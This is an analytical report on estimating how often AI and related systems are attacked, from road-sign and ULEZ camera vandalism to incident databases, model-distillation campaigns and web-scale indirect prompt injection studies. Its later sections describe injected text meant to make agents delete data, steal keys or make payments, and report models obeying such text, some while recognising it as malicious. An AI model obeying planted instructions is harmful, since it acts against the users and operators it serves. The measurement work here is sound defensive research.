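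Moving signs out of reach looks more promising. In Utah, vandals had damaged 2.46% of signs mounted 5 to 7 feet above the road and 0.12% of those above 10 feet. But many of the higher signs probably hang over busy roads, where a vandal would be conspicuous, so raising an ordinary sign by four feet might not cut the rate that much. Signs below 5 feet also had less damage than those at 5 to 7 feet, which suggests that height is not the only factor.

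A carmaker can use these figures to decide which signs to worry about. Yellow signs, which are mostly warnings, had the highest vandalism rate in Utah, at 3.69%. Turn and curve warnings made up 30% of all vandalised signs there, and stop and yield signs together made up 2%. But stop signs, the researchers' usual example, were the most common target in the Iowa counties, so they are neither a rare target nor always the most likely one.

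### London's emission cameras

Vandals mostly damage signs for fun, a few at a time, but a shared grievance can motivate wider sabotage, as it did in London's Ultra Low Emission Zone (ULEZ). Drivers of older, more polluting vehicles pay £12.50 a day to use the zone, and cameras identify their vehicles. In August 2023 the zone expanded to cover the whole city, and Transport for London (TfL) was installing 2,750 cameras for the expansion. Opponents cut the cables, stole the cameras or blocked their view, and some posted videos of themselves doing it.

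Police released running totals during the year, and these appeared in City AM's *ULEZ camera vandalism ‘will not stop’ London expansion*, BBC News' *Ulez*, LBC's *More than 750 Ulez-related crimes recorded by Met Police* (2023) and ITV News' *Nearly 1,000 Ulez cameras damaged or stolen in seven months*. Subtracting each total from the next gives the number recorded in each period.

| Period in 2023 | Offences recorded | Average per month |
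|---|---|---|
| April to July | 288 | 72 |
| August | 222 | 222 |
| September | 285 | 285 |
| October | 192 | 192 |
| Total | 987 | 141 |

Attacks tripled in August, the month before most of the new charges took effect. TfL had announced the date well in advance, so a forecaster could have predicted a likely peak.

The 987 offences consisted of 767 damaged cameras and 220 stolen ones. At that pace there would be about 1,690 offences a year, or 0.6 for each of the 2,750 new cameras. That rate could be too low, because TfL was still installing cameras until the end of August, so fewer than 2,750 were there to attack for most of the period. September and October alone, when the cameras should have been in place, give a rate of 1.0 per camera-year. The 0.6 figure could also be too high, because the offences include any attacks on cameras that were already in the older parts of the zone, but the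 2,750 doesn't include those cameras.

It is also unclear what counts as one offence. By 1 August police had recorded 288 crimes, but they had reports of 185 damaged cables, 164 stolen cameras and 38 obscured cameras, a total of 387. Some crimes may have been counted under two headings, for example when someone cut a cable and then took the camera. By the end of August the running total of stolen cameras had fallen slightly, to about 160, so the police had probably changed how they sorted the reports.

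Of the three kinds of damage, only obscuring a camera manipulates the system's input. It accounted for 38 of the 387 reports, about a tenth. In the rest, people determined to stop these cameras from reading number plates broke or stole the equipment, which fits the argument that attackers prefer the simplest method. If all 2,750 cameras had been up since April, the 38 cases would amount to 0.04 per camera-year.

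Later figures are less reliable. In a 2024 reply to a records request, the Metropolitan Police said its data covered only damage reported by TfL, not reports from officers or the public. The person asking had referred to a spreadsheet with more than 1,700 entries. South West Londoner's *More than 4,500 ULEZ camera vandalisations since March 2023* gives a much higher count from campaigners, 4,536 damaged cameras in little over a year, which would put the rate well above one per camera-year. The campaigners oppose the scheme and collected reports from supporters, so they had a reason to overcount. TfL said only that the damage had cost it much less than the £45 million this number might suggest.

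### How much a grievance adds

Vandals ruin about 0.013 signs per sign-year in North Carolina, while London recorded about 0.6 offences per camera-year, a rate more than forty times as high. Other reasonable choices would lower this ratio to about 16 (using the highest estimate for North Carolina) or raise it to about 80 (using only September and October in London).

This is far from a controlled comparison. The North Carolina rate excludes signs with small bullet holes that drivers can still read, while the London rate includes cut cables, even those an engineer repaired the same day. Cameras also cost people money, which signs do not, so some of the difference would remain even without an organised campaign. But no plausible correction brings the two rates close together. Something similar happened in France, where the Yellow Vest protest movement vandalised 60% of the country's speed cameras,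 according to *How Speed Cameras Are Fighting Off Vandalism (And Bullets)* (Badree, 2026).

Money alone does not explain the attacks on London's ULEZ cameras, because destroying one camera among thousands saves a driver very little and risks a criminal record. The UK Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2025) reports that TfL attributed the spread of the attacks to an organised group, which it believed included most offenders, encouraged lone copycats and made the attacks a source of prestige on social media. Campaigners kept a public database of suspected camera locations and each camera's latest status. An anti-ULEZ Facebook group with more than 40,000 members celebrated the damage.

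This kind of support helps newcomers start by showing them where the cameras are and how others attacked them, and it gives them an audience afterwards. It also means that attacks are not independent. If 100 unconnected vandals each act once every few years, the yearly total will stay fairly steady, but if they all read the same online group, one video can set off dozens of attacks in a week.

A single average rate describes such a risk poorly. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance each year that an organised campaign will form against a type of roadside device. If the rate is 0.6 during a campaign and 0.013 otherwise, the expected rate is

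0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.013 ≈ 0.042

The rate of 0.042 is about three times the ordinary rate of 0.013, which would be the actual rate in 19 years out of 20. An operator may prefer to see ordinary and exceptional years separately, since a budget based on 0.042 would be too high in most years and far too low in an exceptional one.

### Arrests, armour and secrecy

By the end of October 2023, police had arrested five people over the cameras, or one for every 200 offences. They had charged three of them, and one of those cases had been dropped. In a later reply, the Metropolitan Police said they had arrested and proceeded against six people since 2019, and had arrested two more who faced no further action. Someone who attacked a single camera had a very small chance of being caught. Some offenders may have attacked many cameras, and their chance of eventually being caught was probably higher than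 1 in 200.

The punishment could be severe in an extreme case. In December 2023 Kevin Rees blew up a camera with a home-made bomb that damaged property up to 100 metres away, and in October 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The Metropolitan Police's *Man jailed for 15 years over ULEZ camera explosion* (2026) adds that workers had installed the camera that day and that someone else, acting separately, had already cut it down.

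TfL also made the cameras harder to damage. RAC's *Vandalism of ULEZ camera leads to ‘armoured’ response to vigilantes* (2023) describes steel cases to protect the wires, at a cost on top of the £140 million for installing the 2,750 cameras. The cases do little to stop someone from sawing through the whole pole. The monthly totals don't show whether the armour worked. Offences peaked in September, after TfL had begun adding protection, and fell by a third in October. The fall could be due to the armour, or to protesters losing interest once the zone was running. The armour did not end the campaign, as TfL was still describing repeated attacks in the regulator's ruling of January 2025.

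TfL also refused to publish what it had spent on camera equipment after the expansion, because the figure would reveal how much damage the attackers had done and encourage them. The Information Commissioner's Office agreed that disclosure would probably lead to more damage. Withholding the figure was sensible for TfL, but this kind of secrecy makes forecasting harder, because operators under heavy attack have the strongest reason to keep quiet. A robotaxi or AI company that publishes no figures on attacks may have had none, or may be withholding them for the same reason as TfL.

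### Aircraft, navigation signals and robotaxis

Aviation provides reference classes for interference with sensors. Pilots in the United States tell the Federal Aviation Administration when someone aims a laser at their aircraft. The airline association IATA and the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, track jamming, which drowns out satellite navigation signals, and spoofing, which replaces them with false ones.

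Laser strikes and jamming involve very different offenders. Anyone can buy a laser pointer and aim it at a passing plane, so laser strikes are more like shooting paintballs at road signs. Laser reports per flight would therefore be a fair starting point for estimating how often people will dazzle a robotaxi's cameras for amusement. Armed forces do much of the large-scale jamming and spoofing, mostly in and around conflict zones, and often affect airliners they aren't targeting, so a worldwide average for jamming would be too high for most routes and much too low for a few. It would also be a poor guide to whether a criminal will spoof a delivery robot's position, which takes different equipment and has a different purpose.

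Attacks on robotaxis target the vehicles themselves, but published reports seldom include the denominator needed to calculate a rate. For the Waymo cars destroyed in Los Angeles, for example, a forecaster would need to know how many cars were in the city and for how long.

Until an operator has its own records, it can use the sign and camera rates as the ends of a wide range for all kinds of sabotage. A fleet of 500 robotaxis would have about 6 or 7 incidents a year at North Carolina's rate for signs, and about 300 at London's rate for cameras. If a tenth of them involved blocking or misleading the sensors, as in London, the fleet would face between about 1 and 30 adversarial attacks a year. Robotaxis are better protected than a sign on a country road, so there is reason to start near the bottom of the range. The estimate should move towards the top if local opponents begin to organise, for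 instance by sharing the cars' locations or praising attacks online.

The table lists the recorded rates, motive and protection for each case. Only rows with the same unit can be compared directly.

| Target | Main motive | Protection | Recorded level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs in North Carolina | Opportunistic vandalism | Little, especially on quiet roads | 0.013 to 0.039 per sign-year |
| Utah signs at 5 to 7 feet | Opportunistic vandalism | Within easy reach | 2.46% vandalised when surveyed |
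| Utah signs above 10 feet | Opportunistic vandalism | Out of reach | 0.12% vandalised when surveyed |
| Wisconsin signs, 1975 | Opportunistic vandalism | Before the campaign and new law | 0.75 cases per mile of highway a year |
| Wisconsin signs, 1977 to 1982 | Opportunistic vandalism | After the campaign and new law | 0.24 cases per mile of highway a year |
| London cameras, April to October 2023 | Organised opposition to a charge | Few arrests, armour added during the period | 0.6 offences per camera-year |
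| London cameras, September and October 2023 | Organised opposition to a charge | Few arrests, some cameras armoured | 1.0 offences per camera-year |

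## Reading the record of attacks on machine-learning systems

Rates for signs and cameras are indirect evidence, but there is also some direct evidence of attacks on machine-learning systems. Volunteers and institutes collect incidents in public databases, researchers survey the people who build the systems, and some operators publish figures on abuse. All of these sources miss many attacks, for different reasons.

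### Incident databases

In June 2025 the AI Incident Database had more than 1,000 entries, an OECD monitor had more than 4,500, and MITRE ATLAS had 31 case studies. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024, since updated) compared these with six other collections. Five of the nine rely on public information such as research papers and news reports, so they miss most attacks that companies don't disclose.

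A large database can be a poor source on attacks. Most of the AI Incident Database has nothing to do with security. It gained 279 incidents between the start of 2025 and the publication of CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, which describes it as an effort to track harm that has actually occurred. It may therefore omit failed attacks, although CISA's rule for software would count them. Some of the attacks it does include are ordinary hacking. Of eight cases that *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) took from the database, six were traditional attacks and two were adversarial.

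Attacks are also hard to identify afterwards. Draft standards for reporting AI incidents build on an OECD format with 29 fields, such as who suffered harm. According to Bieringer and colleagues, none of the fields covers the attacker or what the attacker was able to do.

MITRE ATLAS covers only security, but its case studies include both real attacks and tests. MITRE (2024) described a new batch as coming from real attacks or "realistic red teaming exercises", in which testers play the attacker. EC-Council, which trains security staff, counts 57 case studies and calls them all real-world, so a forecaster who took that description literally would count the tests as attacks.

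Since September 2025 MITRE has labelled each technique with the strength of the evidence for it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) calls a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic test, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The "realized" label shows that an attack has happened but not how often, because a technique that one person used once gets the same label as one that criminals use every day.

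Growth in the catalogue also does not show that attacks are increasing. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 member organisations added more than 20 case studies and made it easier for outsiders to submit them. This effort would probably have produced more entries even if attackers had done nothing new.

### Eight well-known cases

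Raff and colleagues began their search for real attacks on machine learning with the ATLAS list. They dropped every case that had no detailed account elsewhere or relied on human effort alone, then added some well-known research presented as practical or real-world. They checked each of the resulting eight cases against their six reasons for discounting an attack.

| Case | Reasons for discounting it | Real attack? |
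|---|---|---|
| Harmless text added to malware to fool the Cylance detector | Testers disclosed the flaw | No |
| Copying a machine-translation service | Academic work without malice; a real attacker would not reach the goal | No |
| Leak of a face recognition company's code and training data | Outsiders disclosed the flaw | None known |
| Patterned hat that hides a face from recognition | Academic work; easier route available; a real attacker would not reach the goal | No |
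| Copying and evading Proofpoint's spam filter | Testers disclosed the flaw; the rest of the filter still worked | No |
| False faces at a Chinese government tax office | Better protection was available | Yes |
| Bing copying Google's search results | None | Disputed |
| Sound that fools a voice-based identity check | Academic work; better protection available; a real attacker would not reach the goal | No |

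Only the Bing case passes all six tests, but it is a poor example of an attack on machine learning. In 2011 Google presented evidence that Microsoft was tracking people's searches through browsers and copying the results. Microsoft denied copying them in the way Google described. Raff and colleagues note that neither side needed any machine learning.

The tax office case is a much better example. Thieves stole photographs of other people and made deepfakes that moved convincingly enough to pass a face check. They billed the government under the stolen identities and took $77 million. Raff and colleagues discount the case because the office could have used fingerprints or made people register in person. Either would have been a sensible precaution, but the theft still happened. Excluding only the cases in which no attack took place leaves one clear attack and one disputed one.

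The review suggests that a forecaster should read each case in a published list before counting it. It does not show that an eighth or a quarter of reported attacks are real, since the researchers chose some of the eight because other papers cite them often. It also does not cover unpublished attacks.

### Tay and attacks made by hand

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is not in the table because users corrupted it by typing to it. Tay learned from its Twitter conversations as they happened. Users sent it offensive messages, and within 24 hours it was posting harmful messages of its own. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) uses Tay to illustrate how systems that train on live data are open to poisoning.

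Raff and colleagues report that they looked specifically for black-box poisoning and found no cases, and they suggest that such attacks are too difficult. But Tay fits the description. Its attackers knew almost nothing about the model and changed its behaviour in less than a day through the data it learned from. Whether their review contains zero cases or one therefore depends on a rule they applied before they began. Difficulty may explain why nobody has found a technically sophisticated case, but it didn't prevent the crude attack on Tay.

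Excluding Tay makes sense for the paper's question, which was whether companies need to build hardened models. Checking the data before training on it would have protected Tay better than hardening the model, and the paper recommends such checks. But an operator estimating how often strangers will try to corrupt a chatbot should count Tay.

Even then, nobody can say how many attempts it represents. It could count as one incident or as one attempt per user who took part, though some of those users may have been rude to the chatbot without meaning to teach it anything.

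### Asking organisations

Surveys can reach incidents that never became public, provided that they ask about incidents. The 2020 survey of 28 companies and other organisations mostly asked about fears. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each organisation and asked which attack would affect it most. Ten answers named poisoning, six named model stealing, and two named adversarial examples, the altered inputs that most research is about. Nobody chose physical attacks, perhaps because none of the organisations made cars or drones. (The published answers add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one.)

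Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning ranked high because Tay was famous, and one financial company mentioned Tay when describing its worries. If they are right, the ranking partly reflects which attacks people had heard of. About nine in ten organisations also said they lacked the tools to secure their models. An organisation without such tools may not notice an attack, so the absence of a report is weak evidence that none occurred.

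The first estimate of unreported incidents came two years later in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, for which Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever experienced a circumvention of an AI system at work. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and the researchers sorted their short descriptions by hand.

| What the person described | People | Share of all 139 |
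|---|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 | 3.6% |
| A data breach | 6 | 4.3% |
| Another kind of attack, such as stealing computing power | 4 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to tell | 9 | 6.5% |

Most of the reports behind the 17.3% describe ordinary crime or are too vague to use, and even the 3.6% is uncertain. Two of the five people behind that figure described self-driving vehicles that misread images, but doubted that anyone had caused the errors deliberately. Another reported users who flooded a job-search system to improve their chances. The last two reported poisoning. In one of these cases, which is unlike anything in the usual research, staff who labelled training data at a partner company stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them.

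The share falls to 2.2% without the two doubtful cases, and would rise to 10% if all nine vague answers described attacks on machine learning. With five cases among 139 people, the true share could also be between about 1% and 8% from sampling error alone.

None of these figures is a yearly rate, because the question had no time limit. If the respondents had worked with deployed models for two years on average, 3.6% would mean about 1.8% a year. The 3.6% is also a share of people rather than organisations, and the sample was far from random. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and through online groups, including one for users of a toolkit that tests models against attacks. Nine people declined because they felt they knew too little or the topic did not concern them, which probably pushed the share up. One declined to protect confidentiality, and others with something to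 hide may not have replied.

The researchers found no sign that an organisation's size, industry or experience with AI predicted whether it had been attacked. Only 24 people reported a circumvention of any kind, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference.

A follow-up study, *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail about individual attacks. It combines earlier reports with new ones into a set of 32 incidents. It found that public accounts usually omit facts about the company and its system that would help explain the attacker's motive. Many of the incidents followed from neglect of ordinary security and privacy practice. The set helps explain how attacks happen, but it can't be used to calculate how often they happen because it doesn't record how many systems were exposed to attack.

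The newest survey adds little on this point. Kakkad and colleagues questioned 12 professionals, found through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni network. Those with a background in security worried more about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning alone made no clear difference. Four of the eight who had worked with neural networks saw possible security problems in the type commonly used for images. These answers measure perceived danger, and 12 people are too few to estimate a rate of a few per cent. The 2022 survey is still the better starting point for attacks that companies don't publicise, even though it is older and includes only five cases.

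### Fields where attack is constant

ID.me faced 80,000 attempts to fool it in six months, or more than 400 a day at one company. MITRE ATLAS had collected 33 case studies in total by September 2025. The two numbers are compatible because the catalogue's maintainers want examples that teach something new, rather than repeats of a known attack such as wearing a rubber mask.

Face verification, payment fraud, spam and malware all follow this pattern because people were already cheating in these areas before models were introduced. Raff and colleagues describe attacks on banks as a continuous threat because the rewards are so high, though they give no rate. By contrast, they know of no adversarial attacks on hospitals' models, because criminals who target hospitals can make more money from ransomware with less effort.

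As with the phishing pages, crude methods are often enough. Malware writers, for example, can hide a program's contents with widely available "packing" tools. Raff and colleagues consider this easier than using machine learning to design a file that a detector will misjudge.

People in these fields may stop thinking of such tricks as attacks. One participant in the 2022 survey had seen users post different comments to find out which ones triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, and then share what they learned. This is black-box evasion done by hand, but the participant mentioned it only later, when asked about a different kind of attack, and the researchers did not include it in their five cases.

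ID.me's 80,000 attempts would be a rate of 0.4% if it ran 20 million checks in those six months, and 2% if it ran 4 million. An operator also has to find the attempts that its filters missed. Random audits help by setting an upper limit on the share of predictions that are attacks. If reviewers examine 3,000 randomly chosen predictions and find no attack, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000, as long as the reviewers would recognise an attack.

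An operator in one of these fields should therefore start from its own fraud or abuse records, even if ATLAS contains nothing similar. For attacks with no established group of cheats behind them, forecasters have had to reason about who would bother to attack, and that reasoning has now proved wrong in one important case.

### Model theft and the distillation campaigns

In 2025 Raff and colleagues called model theft unrealistic. They argued that a rival has little reason to steal a model instead of building one, since a copy can be no better than the original and always arrives later. They cited an OpenAI language model that Microsoft had licensed for $1 billion. Within about a year, open-source developers had reproduced much of its ability and released the result for free. For a translation service with 100 languages, they calculated that a thief would have to repeat the attack for more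 than 5,000 language pairs to copy the whole service.

Their summary of the risks was milder than their argument. They rated model theft by outsiders as "solvable", meaning that it could happen but companies had good ways to limit it, and gave it a low probability and a high cost.

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

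The agencies say the companies tried to get around restrictions by sending requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. They also describe teams of developers sharing premium subscriptions to save money, and software that switched to another route when an AI provider blocked one.

Anthropic had already reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Just Security recounts. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. A forecaster could count the activity Anthropic reported as three attacks, 24,000 or 16 million. Three is the most useful count for a forecast, because each campaign followed from one company's decision. The OECD monitor's entry for the agencies' announcement,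 *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), records years of activity by six companies as one event.

The Chinese embassy in Washington has rejected such accusations, calling an earlier White House claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. TechRadar quotes the embassy as saying that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials, in talks in July 2026, defended distillation as a standard technique.

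The agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate research method, but they object to disguised access, broken terms of use and the scale of the copying. The same distinction determines what counts as an attack. Training a small model on a larger one's answers with permission is not an attack, but opening thousands of false accounts to get those answers without permission is, because it manipulates access to the system.

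The accusers have commercial and political interests, and some details in the advisory are doubtful. According to the advisory, DeepSeek was copying Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of 2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September. Its list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had let anyone download. These errors or unexplained details weaken individual claims more than the overall accusation. Reuters separately reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output.

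It is less clear how much the copying helped. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has argued that distilled models' abilities may not last as methods of detecting distillation improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

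If the accusations are broadly right, the argument against expecting model theft was wrong about what a thief wants. A copy that is slightly worse and a few months late can still be very valuable if it is cheap. The copier also doesn't need the whole model. The agencies list particular skills that the companies wanted, such as software engineering, legal work and step-by-step reasoning, so the 5,000 language pairs were the wrong comparison. A company could also build its own model and train it on the stolen answers, so stealing did not have to replace building.

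Raff and colleagues limited their ratings to the average company, and those ratings may still be right. The campaigns targeted a handful of developers with the world's strongest models. A forecaster should now treat attempted extraction as close to certain for such a developer, but has little new reason to expect it against a shop's fraud model.

The agencies say the copying began in late 2024, before the paper that called it unrealistic came out. If so, the crime was already happening in 2025 without a public count, which is a problem for anyone who forecasts from the public record.

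### Correcting for attacks nobody recorded

An attack enters the record only if somebody notices and reports it, and both steps are unreliable for AI systems. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, existing incident-response procedures largely don't cover model theft or manipulated inputs, and there is no clear way to detect these attacks or trace who was responsible. Bieringer and colleagues point out that a company may also be unable to explain an attack without revealing its data or model, which gives it a reason not to report the attack.

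If a forecaster can estimate how often each step happens, the correction is simple:

true count = recorded count ÷ (share detected × share reported)

Suppose a trade body collects reports of attacks on the models of its 200 member companies, and receives 30 reports in a year. The companies detect 20% of attempts and report 10% of those they detect. The true number of attempts is then 30 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1) = 1,500, or 7.5 per company per year, compared with 0.15 in the raw record.

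The result depends heavily on two numbers that are usually guesses. Halving or doubling both of them gives a very wide range.

| Share detected | Share reported | Estimated attempts | Per organisation-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 375 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 10% | 1,500 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 5% | 6,000 | 30 |

The shares are therefore worth measuring, even roughly. To measure detection, a company can run test attacks without warning the staff who monitor the system. If they notice 10 out of 50, the share is about 20%. The company can also compare two separate ways of finding real attacks. Suppose an automatic filter finds 60, a team that reads customer complaints finds 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The filter caught 12 of the team's 40, or 30%. If it caught the same share of all attacks, the total would be about 200. The true total is probably higher, because the filter and the team are likely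 to notice the same clumsy attacks. To measure the share reported, the trade body could, with a few members' permission, compare their internal logs with what they sent in.

The correction can also make the estimate too high, because some reports will be accidents or duplicates and the formula multiplies those too. If only three in five of the 30 reports are genuine, as in the 2022 survey without its two doubtful cases, the forecaster should start from 18, which lowers the estimate from 1,500 to 900.

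Corrections for undetected attacks need to differ by type of attack. Failed attempts against a filter appear in its log, but a successful evasion looks like an ordinary approved payment, so applying one detection rate to both will tend to undercount the attacks that do the most harm. If a database accepts only cases that caused harm, no correction can recover the number of failed attacks, because the database excludes them all.

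The formula is also unreliable when the recorded count is zero, because it then estimates zero attacks however small the chance of recording one. With a 20% chance of detection and a 10% chance of a report, each attack has a 2% chance of reaching the trade body. If there were 150 attacks in a year, there would be about a 5% chance that none were recorded. An empty record from these 200 companies would therefore rule out thousands of attacks a year, but it would not rule out a hundred.

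## Measuring prompt injection against AI agents

Indirect prompt injection on the web is easier to count than most other attacks on AI systems. Companies rarely disclose attacks on their models, but instructions planted in a public web page have to stay online for AI agents to read them. Researchers can therefore count attempts, including failed ones, without help from the victims, and can check old copies of a page to see when the text appeared.

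### Searching 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari and colleagues published the most thorough count so far in April 2026. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves billions of web pages each month. They collected injected text from research papers and incident reports, then varied the wording to produce 3,963 search phrases. Many were variations on telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions.

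The phrases matched 27,860 passages. Many came from tutorials, news stories and code samples that discuss prompt injection without attempting it. Two reviewers grouped matches with the same wording and placement, labelled the groups by hand, and checked the unresolved cases one at a time. They kept 43% of the passages, the 12,075 instances mentioned earlier. The number of websites fell by a larger share, from 999 to 285.

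The researchers treated every match in an HTTP header as genuine without this inspection, because these phrases have no ordinary use there. HTTP headers are lines of technical information that a web server sends with each page and that browsers don't display.

| Who placed the text | Instances | Pages | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site operators | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors, such as employers advertising jobs | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
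| Users, for example in comments | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Website users wrote less than 2% of the injected text, but their text appeared on more than a quarter of the affected websites. An agent's developer therefore can't rule out injected text on a site just because the site's owner is trustworthy.

The count covers injected text that was online at a single point in time, so it is not a yearly rate. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained injected text. If the other third gained it during the year, people were adding it to about 3 pages per million a year, not counting text removed before October. But an agent can encounter old text as easily as new text, so the earlier figure of 8 pages per million is more useful to an agent's operator.

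### What the text is for

To study the aims, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 instances from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. They found these instances by searching for the same phrases, so the instances can't be used to estimate how common injection is. The shares below add up to more than 100% because one text can have several aims.

| Aim | Instances | Share of all 15,387 |
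|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protect content or personal information | 4,093 | 27% |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 20% |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% |

The study classes disruption as offensive, although some of it looks like site owners retaliating against companies that copy their pages. One text is a request for random numbers followed by an objection to the use of the site for training AI. Only 157 instances were instructions to run a command, such as one that deletes files or a database. Together with the 13 attempts to steal data, these make up about 1% of the total.

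Much of the injected text is copied from templates, 54 of which account for 95% of the instances. The most common, a request for random numbers, accounts for 3,504. A filter that recognised these templates would catch most of today's injected text, but attackers could evade it by rewording.

### Other scans of the web

In the same month, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, its own search of Common Crawl. The researchers searched for well-known phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each passage fitted the page around it, and then reviewed the results by hand. They sorted the text into pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, search promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, and malicious text meant to steal or destroy data.

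Google mostly found individual site owners running pranks or experiments, along with businesses that wanted AI assistants to recommend them. One site sent AI readers to a second page that never finished loading. The few attempts to steal data were simple. Researchers had published more advanced methods in 2025, but Google found no significant use of them.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no underlying counts, so the increase is hard to interpret. It could easily be chance if cases rose from 25 to 33, but not if they rose from 2,500 to 3,300. Google expects further growth because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers are automating their work.

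Security companies report more dangerous aims. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found that 28.6% of the injected text it detected was meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 6.2% to make unauthorised payments. Unit 42 gives two figures for attempts to get past AI content moderation, 9.5% in the body text and 5.5% in a chart. The higher figure is probably right, since the chart's shares add up to about 100% only with that figure.

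Unit 42 doesn't report how many pages it examined, so these shares can't be turned into a rate. It also judges severity by what would happen if an AI system followed the hidden instructions. An instruction to delete the AI's database therefore counts as critical, even if its writer was joking.

Unit 42's best example of a serious attempt is a scam page advertising military glasses, which it reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 injection attempts, hidden in different ways and meant to persuade an AI ad checker to approve it. Whoever made it had a clear financial motive and took far more trouble than the pranksters, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed ad checker.

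Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live pages that the security company Forcepoint found. They include attempts to steal a password-like API key, delete files and take a $5,000 payment. The payment page is on a website that Unit 42 also lists, so adding the two companies' cases would count it twice. Other pages look less threatening, such as one with instructions to write a poem about corn. Sewani takes the shared wording across sites as a sign of organised tooling, but people copying a joke from each other would produce the same pattern. Khodayari and colleagues also found no evidence of coordination.

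Both companies sell protection against these pages, so they have a reason to emphasise the worst ones. Their cases are good evidence that people attempt theft and fraud this way, but weak evidence of how often they do.

A newer scan also found that most injection attempts were pranks. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026), working for the security company Signals Corps, examined the headers of 217 million page responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 edition. Headers written for AI systems came from 7,959 sites, and nearly all directed agents to another resource. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, 22 of which were pranks. The company later scanned files that 113,457 sites had published for AI systems and found two injection attempts.

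Andrews looked only at headers, in a sample less than a fifth as large as the earlier one, so the difference between the earlier 285 sites and Andrews's 30 doesn't show that injection has declined.

### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow the text that people have planted. They picked 100 different injected texts and asked 13 models to summarise the page containing each one. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs, and they checked every answer by hand.

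| Form of the page | Runs in which the model obeyed | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, the page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models reading plain text followed injected instructions most often, in 8% of runs. This is probably because a page's code shows which passages are hidden from human readers. Converting the page to plain text removes those clues, so the injected instruction looks like part of the article.

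Some of the rates are low partly because long pages exceeded what some models could read, which caused runs to fail. Excluding the failed runs raises the rate to about 1.4% for HTML and about 0.3% for raw responses, so the failures don't explain most of the gap. Developers who send agents plain text to save money may be making them easier to redirect.

The two closed-source models, GPT-5.4 and Seed 2.0 mini, pointed out the injected text in 25% of runs and obeyed it in 0.6%. In six runs across all the models, a model identified the injected instruction as malicious but still followed it.

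Across all 5,200 runs, the models followed the injected instructions 81 times, or 1.6%. This figure comes from a single task with no tools, so it doesn't show how often an agent would send an email or make a payment. The sample also gave each distinct text equal weight, regardless of how many pages it appeared on.

Text that attackers write to make money may work more often. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In one, a fake documentation page for a Python library contained instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. Zscaler built its own agent and ran it on 26 models, four of which made the payment.

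The other campaign imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency service. Two models accepted the fake site as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real site. An agent that checks a second source may therefore be much harder to fool than its model alone.

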